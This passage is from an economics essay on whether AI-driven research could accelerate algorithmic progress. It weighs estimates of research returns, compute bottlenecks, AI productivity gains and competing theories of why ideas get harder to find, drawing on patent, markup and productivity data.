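Tadepalli's preferred measure is the falling cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on a science test, since this cost determines how many AI researchers a given stock of computers can support. Excluding the effect of better hardware, this cost fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. Pooling this measure with three based on training gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth accelerate, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.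 Another weakness is that the data cover different periods, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the cost figures run only from April 2024 to November 2025.

Chan and colleagues list biases in both directions. Growing computing power probably inflated past estimates of r. But most estimates leave out gains from later training and better tools around the model, and including these would raise the estimates. Using author counts to measure research effort can bias the estimates either way.

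### Whether labour can replace experiments

An r estimated from past research applies to AI researchers only if adding more of them speeds up research as much as adding human researchers did. If each idea needs an experiment on scarce computers, adding AI researchers may only lengthen the wait for those computers.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of one input to another when the relative price of the first falls by 1%. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce computing power, and the condition r > 1 still applies. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then accelerate only if φ were above 1, in which case it would have accelerated even with a constant number of human researchers.

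Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. If computing power and employees are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using far more computing power per employee.

Whitfill and Wu's first analysis gives a σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, of 2.58. Their second analysis allows for the possibility that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model, so it counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford. These experiments became more expensive relative to salaries because training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model,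 but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers wouldn't help without more experiments.

Better algorithms don't help in the second version. If they halve the cost of an experiment at a given level of performance, they also make the next frontier model better for the same money, so the experiments have to reach a higher level of performance too. Cheaper extrapolation from small experiments would help, but only if it kept improving.

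There are reasons to doubt both results. The sample has only 27 observations, one per company per year, and some of the salaries come from job advertisements. Adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were right. The second version depends heavily on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing over time, so they set it at one third of training computing for every company and year, which amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs, far more than that ratio implies.

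A direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and measure what they produce. Cunningham and co-authors suggest using AI labour to make this cheaper, or asking research managers how much faster their research would go with twice the staff, twice the computers, or both.

### How strong the feedback is now

The estimates of r so far apply to a future in which AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also contains a test for the present, when people still do much of the research.

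Cunningham and co-authors distinguish two feedback loops in AI research. In the *self-feedback loop*, better algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and its strength is φ. In the *core feedback loop*, better algorithms produce more capable models, which then contribute to research. Its strength is the product of the responses along the way. Let c be the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and e the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if

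φ + λ · e · c > 1

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by β turns this into

r · e · c > 1

so the effort feedback μ is e times c. The rearrangement is useful because growth rates reveal r, but not φ and λ separately. For that reason Cunningham and co-authors give no separate number for either loop.

They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and treat each point as an equal proportional increase. Across past models, doubling the computing power used in training added about 4.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, c is 6.5 in these units.

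Acceleration then requires e to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, studies had not established that AI sped up engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

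Cunningham and co-authors think fourfold is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which were also self-reported. The table shows what each figure would imply over the same 16 points, and how high r would have to be for progress to accelerate.

| Reported productivity gain | Gain per index point | μ | r needed for acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
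| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |

The table shows that the threshold depends on r. With Epoch AI's tenfold annual efficiency gain and an r of 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the 9% estimate would be above it. So the finding that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining holds only if r is near 1 or the fourfold gain is overstated. Some doubt about the gain seems warranted, since employees tend to report how much faster they do their own tasks, and research also involves waiting for experiments.

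The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year. If most of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent one would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold even if r is 1. Cunningham and co-authors think the response is probably rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

Spending data offer another way to estimate e. If a company minimises its costs, it spends on each input in proportion to how much that input contributes. Then e equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI models, multiplied by how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies. Older data put the second factor at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the threshold, at least half of the research budget would therefore have to go on running AI models, and at the low end of the range even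 the whole budget would fall just short.

No company publishes that share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but the starting level is unknown, so this could still be a small part of the total. Such rapid growth also undermines the assumption that research effort only triples each year. If effort is now growing faster than that but algorithms are not improving any faster, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

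### What the same β can hide

Even a perfect measurement of β would not be enough to identify what determines its value. With spillovers and no duplication, β equals θ(1 − γ), so many pairs of θ and γ are consistent with the estimate of 3.1 for the economy.

| Spillover exponent γ | Tail exponent θ | Median improvement when an idea succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 12% |
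| 0.8 | 15.5 | 4.6% |
| 0.9 | 31 | 2.3% |

All four rows give the same growth path for the same research effort, so data on total productivity and total effort cannot distinguish them, but data on the sizes of individual improvements could. θ is much higher in a field where the typical success adds 2% than in one where it adds 25%, and once we know θ and β we can solve for γ. This calculation assumes that improvements are independent records from a Pareto tail, and its results would be misleading if people saved up small gains before reporting them.

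Processes without random search could also produce a β of 3.1. Researchers may have taken the easy ideas first, or inventions may have moved further apart, as in Ganguli's account. Or the average researcher may have become less productive as the profession expanded, in which case measured effort grew faster than actual effort.

The reason ideas get harder to find makes little difference to a forecast while research goes on as before, because every cause gives the same equation. The cause matters more once AI changes how research works. Better prediction of which ideas will succeed could lower β if people have been finding the easy ideas first, but if ideas come from a fixed distribution, it would multiply the effective number of draws and leave β unchanged. If β is high because human specialists struggle to absorb each other's work, it might be much lower for AI researchers that can read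 everything. If the tail is lognormal, β was lower in the past than it is now and will keep rising as the frontier advances, whether humans or AI do the research.

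## Checking the search account against the evidence and its rivals

Every explanation of why ideas get harder to find predicts falling research productivity, so we can't use the fall to test whether researchers look for ideas the way search models assume. These models also make predictions about patents and profits, but the predictions all differ between Kortum's model, in which researchers draw from a Pareto tail, and Jones's recipe model, in which they draw combinations of ingredients from a thin tail.

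| | Kortum: Pareto tail | Jones: recipes, thin tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patents per year | Constant | Rise exponentially |
| Average improvement per patent | Constant percentage | Shrinking percentage |
| Markups | Constant on average | Shrink towards zero |
| Productivity gaps between products | Constant | Shrink towards zero |
| Rate at which new techniques displace old ones | Constant | Rises exponentially |

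### Patent counts

Kortum wanted to explain why US inventors received about 40,000 patents in 1915, 1950 and 1985. But Jones reports that in 2019 the US patent office granted 390,000 patents, 186,000 of them to US inventors. In Kortum's model, growth is proportional to the flow of patents, so Jones reckons the rise should have made the US economy grow eight times as fast.

Jones prefers the total patent count to the domestic one because a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever people invented them. That is the right choice for this test, since a foreign invention can also beat the best technique. But foreign firms may have filed for more US patents partly because they sold more in the United States, and then the total would overstate the rise in invention.

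A more serious objection is that reforms around 1980 changed patent law. A patent may not mean what it did before, and the true flow of valuable ideas could still be constant. Jones answers with a count of breakthrough patents from Bryan Kelly and co-authors, who classed a patent as a breakthrough if its text differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones. Inventors would presumably have patented such ideas under either the old law or the new one.

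Breakthroughs rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980 and about eightfold between 1980 and 2002. From 1950 to 2002 they grew by 3.9% a year, or by 2.0% excluding computers and electronics. Jones also looks at patents in 129 classes of technology between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge in patenting. Patents declined in only eight classes, mostly in shrinking industries such as leather and railways, and the weighted average growth rate was 3.6% a year. Academic publications have grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970, though paper counts may reflect the number of researchers more than what they find.

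These figures are hard to reconcile with a constant flow, but they don't show smooth exponential growth either. Breakthroughs collapsed during the Second World War and were roughly flat from 1950 to 1980. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, 2026) track breakthroughs to 2011 and find that they plummeted after the computing and internet boom, then started to recover. Neither search model produces such bursts. The bursts look more like Evenson and Kislev's account, in which basic research opens a new population of ideas and applied research then works through it.

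Kortum's model could also fit the evidence without its assumption of a fixed range of products. It predicts a constant number of patents per product, so if the number of products grew by 3.6% a year, total patents would too. The counts by technology class don't show whether this happened, because computing covers far more products today than it did in 1950. So the evidence rules out Kortum's model with a fixed range of products, but it doesn't rule out a Pareto tail.

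If Jones's model is right, we can use the patent counts to estimate the tail, a step that goes beyond the paper. Suppose the tail falls like exp(−x^k). In the long run, patents grow as fast as the number of ingredients, and productivity grows at 1/k times that rate, so

k = growth of patents / growth of productivity

In Kortum's figures for 1957–1989, productivity grew by 1.3% a year in private business and 2.0% in manufacturing. With patents growing by 3.6% a year, k is between 1.8 and 2.8, a range that includes the normal tail (k = 2). With breakthroughs outside computing, which grew by 2.0% a year, k is between 1.0 and 1.5, which includes the exponential tail (k = 1). Growth in this model accelerates if λμ exceeds k(1 − ψ), where ψ is the benefit of past ingredients. If ψ is zero and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, research effort would have to rise by more than k%, or roughly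 1% to 3%, for each 1% rise in the frontier.

### How much ideas are worth

Companies rarely know what each research project earned, which makes it hard to measure the tail more directly from the value of individual ideas. In *Economic returns of research* (1998), Sornette and Zajdenweber used film revenues as a stand-in, arguing that films and research both depend on talent, investment and luck.

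Among the 100 highest-grossing films of 1993, revenues had a Pareto tail with an exponent of about 1.3. *Jurassic Park* took $868 million and the hundredth film about $23 million. For the top films of each year from 1977 to 1994, the exponent was about 1.5, with an error of about 0.3. The exponent for revenue divided by budget was 1.55.

We can't read these exponents as θ, and the use of films is only part of the reason. Even perfect data on the profits from inventions would differ from the search distribution. If the exponents did measure θ, growth would speed up once effort rose by 1.5% for each 1% rise in the frontier, a lower threshold than the 3.1% implied by the estimate for the US economy.

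Profits depend on the market as well as the idea. In Kortum's 1994 model, buyers spend the same amount on every product. A technique twice as good as its predecessor earns a profit of 50% of sales, and one ten times as good earns 90%. The profit share can't exceed 100%, so its distribution has no Pareto tail even though the distribution of quality does. If buyers can switch between products with an elasticity σ, the better products also sell more. Sales are then proportional to quality to the power σ − 1, and a tail exponent of θ for quality becomes

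θ / (σ − 1)

for sales. A measured exponent of 1.5 therefore implies θ = 1.5 if σ is 2, but θ = 4.5 if σ is 4. Differences in market size that have nothing to do with quality thicken the tail of profits further.

We also observe only the ideas that succeeded. This does no harm if the tail is Pareto, because draws above any threshold have the same exponent as the rest, but it misleads if the tail is lognormal. For example, if the log of quality is standard normal, draws near the one-in-a-thousand level look like a Pareto tail with an exponent of about 3.4, while draws near the one-in-a-million level suggest an exponent of about 5. A researcher who studied only successes could report a clean exponent at either level and be wrong about the tail further out.

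Sornette and Zajdenweber mention this danger, citing earlier work showing that a wide lognormal can look like a power law over a large range. They also cite a 1957 study that found a lognormal distribution of scientific output among 88 research staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory. So there is good evidence that a few successes earn most of the money, but it does little to show whether the tail is Pareto or lognormal.

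### Markups that refuse to shrink

Patent counts favour thin tails, but markups don't. With a thin tail, the best technique's percentage lead over the second best keeps shrinking, so markups would shrink too. In the recipe model with 20 ingredients and an exponential tail, the expected best is about 7% above the expected second best. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, the gap falls to about 2% after 69 years. Jones points out that productivity differences between products would shrink in the same way.

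Average markups in the US have instead risen in recent decades, according to Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, which also cites research finding that market leaders are pulling further ahead of their competitors in productivity. Kortum's model predicts a constant markup rather than a rising one, but that is still closer to the facts than a vanishing markup.

Jones shows that the best possible allocation of research in the recipe model would still sustain exponential growth, but explaining why private firms would pay for the research requires another theory of markups.

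One possible explanation is that a leading firm owns many small improvements that its competitors lack. Twenty improvements of 2% each compound to an advantage of 49%. The simple search models exclude this because they assign draws to products at random, so the best and second-best techniques for a product almost always have different owners. If lagging firms have become slower to catch up, leads could lengthen and markups could rise even as individual improvements got smaller. This would reconcile thin tails with rising markups, but it requires an assumption about competition from outside the search model.

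### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009), Benjamin Jones gave a different reason for falling research productivity. Each generation has more to learn before it can contribute anything new, so researchers start later, know a narrower field and need more colleagues.

The evidence comes from inventors' careers. Fort and colleagues summarise it as showing that, as knowledge grows, inventors are older at their first invention and work in larger teams. Benjamin Jones built a model in which these trends lower research productivity, but he did not connect them to aggregate output in the data. Freund (2026) shows that the teams behind US patents have kept growing since about 1980.

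Random search predicts neither trend, because a draw is no harder to make when the frontier is high. The trends are therefore good evidence that search isn't the full explanation, but how much of the fall they explain is less clear. Suppose inventors used to start at 25 and now start at 35, and that they retire at 65, so they have lost a quarter of their working lives. If each invention also takes a team twice as large, it uses 2.7 times as much of researchers' careers as before. Even these generous assumptions explain only a small part of the fall in Bloom and co-authors' measure of research productivity for the US economy, which fell by a factor of 41. The trends could explain the rest only if narrow specialists lost far more by working together than the size of their teams shows.

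We can add the burden to the search model by letting the number of draws per researcher fall by b% when the frontier rises by 1%. With a Pareto tail and no spillovers, this gives

β = θ + b

If AI takes over research, b could fall to zero, because every copy of an AI model starts with everything the model has learned, but θ would not change. If β is 3.1 and b is 1 of that, removing the burden leaves 2.1, and growth would still not accelerate with one-for-one feedback (μ = 1) and no duplication. Removing the burden would be enough by itself to make growth accelerate only if b made up more than two thirds of β.

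A related explanation is that the research profession has expanded to include less talented people. Fort and colleagues cite work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu in which average research productivity falls temporarily as a growing share of workers moves into innovation. If this is right, part of the measured β would disappear once the share of people in research stopped rising. That part would also not apply to copies of a single AI researcher.

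### More patents per dollar

Two papers from 2025 went further and denied that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort and colleagues linked nearly all private US employers to their patents from 1977 to 2021, then separately examined how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth.

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by 2012–2016. They fell when only stock-market-listed companies are counted, which helps explain why earlier studies found a decline. A 10% increase in a firm's accumulated research spending went with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5% more in the 2010s. After controlling for research inputs, Fort and colleagues find a clear long-run decline in average patenting in only two of 18 comparisons, though one of them is the most familiar, patents granted for a given amount of research spending.

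The link from patents to growth did not weaken either. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster at the start of the period and 3.7 points faster at the end. But the part of growth common to all firms, regardless of what they patented, fell from the early 1990s onwards.

This fits poorly with Kortum's model, in which patents per researcher must fall if research effort keeps growing. It fits better with the recipe model, in which researchers can find more and more patentable ideas that are each a smaller percentage improvement. The steady link between patents and growth doesn't refute this, because both are measured as percentage changes. A firm with 100 patents needs ten new ones to raise its stock by 10%, while a firm with 1,000 needs a hundred, so each patent can contribute less even if the measured link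 doesn't weaken.

Fort and colleagues accept part of this point. Their estimates predict that more research yields a larger flow of patents, but the stock of patents need not grow faster as a result. Patents predicted 4 percentage points of five-year sales growth among patenting firms in 1982–1987 and only 2 points in 2012–2017, although research spending had risen substantially. They reply that the growth rate of the total stock of US patents rose over the period, which would not happen if the supply of ideas were steadily falling.

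Much of the disagreement is about what "harder to find" means. An essay published by the OECD gives the example of corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Since yields went from about 100 bushels per acre to 150, growth slowed from 1.5% a year to 1.0%. Ideas became harder to find if progress is measured in percentages, but not if it is measured in bushels. Both descriptions correspond to φ = 0 and β = 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* uses percentages because its claim concerns the exponential growth that ideas produce.

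The percentages matter for acceleration, and the patent evidence, taken at face value, does lower the barrier to acceleration. In the recipe model, a rise in patents per unit of research means that past ingredients help researchers process new ones. If the number of ingredients grew by 3.6% a year for 35 years, it rose 3.5-fold, and a 1.5-fold rise in patents per dollar gives a ψ of about 0.3. With a normal tail, β would then be about 1.4. This estimate is rough because it treats every patent as a record and ignores duplication, but β stays above 1 even on these favourable assumptions.

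### Rising returns and faster obsolescence

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) relates research directly to productivity instead of using patents. It uses Census data on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, with over 670,000 annual observations of individual plants. In the first period, which ended in 1991, a 10% increase in a firm's research was associated with 0.10% higher productivity the next year. In the last period, from 2008 to 2018, the same increase was associated with 0.19% higher productivity. The estimates were similar when the paper used changes in tax credits to isolate shifts in research spending.

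The returns on research rose even more. Assuming knowledge loses 15% of its commercial value each year, the gross annual return rose from 8.8% to 23.5%. Assuming a 30% loss, it rose from 16.0% to 48.3%.

Ando and colleagues then ask why firms didn't simply do more research until the return came back down. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research had fallen, which should have lowered the required return. They find no sign that adjustment costs or employers' power over researchers' pay had risen enough to matter. By elimination, they conclude that innovations now become obsolete faster, so firms need a higher gross return to break even. In the July 2025 version, they add that faster obsolescence slows the accumulation of useful research and so reduces research's contribution to productivity growth.

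A firm can earn a high return on research while the economy earns a low one, because part of what the firm gains from a better product is business that its competitor loses. In Kortum's 1994 model, a firm's productivity growth doesn't depend on its own research, so comparisons between firms can't reveal θ. Firms in that model keep spending because growing markets make each rare success more valuable. Rising research spending therefore doesn't show that research has stayed productive, although Ando and colleagues suggest it does when they ask why managers haven't cut budgets.

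The recipe model predicts faster obsolescence. A technique becomes obsolete when someone finds a better one, so the rate of obsolescence is the rate of new records, which is constant in Kortum's model and rising in Jones's. If techniques are replaced more often but growth is no faster, that suggests each improvement is smaller. In a passage quoted in himaginary's *研究開発の収益の上昇* (2025), Ando and colleagues say that obsolescence rates have doubled. They also accept that narrow fields get fished out, giving transistor counts as an example, but deny that firms' production of ideas has slowed overall.

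Bloom and co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to either paper, though Fort and colleagues thank Bloom, Jones and Kortum for comments. In slides from November, Jones (2025) still says that ideas are getting harder to find and that research spending must keep rising to hold growth at 2%. He adds on the same slide that AI could help.

### Blaming the market

An essay in Asterisk uses the patent evidence to argue that ideas have become harder to sell. Productivity growth depends on better firms winning customers from worse ones, and the essay cites two studies as evidence that this process has weakened. Ryan Decker and co-authors found that the average US firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but that less productive firms gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attributed almost all of the decline in business dynamism to lagging firms failing to catch up with leaders.

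The essay also cites a fall in the stock market value of the average patent as evidence that markets reward good technology less. Smaller improvements would also lower that value, so the fall is consistent with both explanations. The essay's claim that firms produce three times as many breakthroughs per research dollar as in 1977 relies on the 2025 version of Fort and colleagues' paper. In the 2026 version, breakthroughs per dollar rise and then fall, but end higher than they began.

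Timing is a problem for this explanation. Bloom and co-authors trace falling research productivity back to the 1930s, but in Fort and colleagues' data the common part of firms' growth was still rising until the early 1990s. The explanation also fits computer chips poorly, because transistor density doubled every two years for decades, so markets clearly took up the new designs, and each doubling still needed more researchers than the last. It is more plausible for crop yields, because farmers may not plant the best seeds available.

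Productivity statistics for the whole economy mix the effect of ideas with everything else that affects output. Shkliarevsky (2022), in *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?*, reports a critique by Alexey Guzey, who argues that total factor productivity does not measure innovation and that we don't know whether research productivity has fallen. We can still calculate how large the error would have to be to change the result. With research productivity falling by 5% a year and measured productivity rising by 1.6%, β is 3.1. If ideas really added 2.1% a year and weak markets reduced that by half a percentage point, β would be about 2.4. For β to be 1, ideas would have had to add about 5% a year, with weak markets offsetting two thirds of the gain.

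Growth can also accelerate with a high β if effort responds strongly enough. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that exponential growth needs exponentially rising inputs, but notes that growth has accelerated over most of history. Its explanation is that people became better at finding ideas, and put more into the search, faster than ideas became harder to find.

Markets affect that response too. The Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, applies the patent findings to AI and warns that millions of AI researchers might not produce a boom if their ideas don't spread. It names slow diffusion between firms, slower growth of the labour force and incumbents' political influence as possible obstacles. All of these weaken the feedback from ideas through output to research budgets, and better policy could ease some of them. They matter much less for feedback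 within an AI company, which can run more AI researchers on the same computers as soon as it adopts a more efficient algorithm, without waiting for sales.
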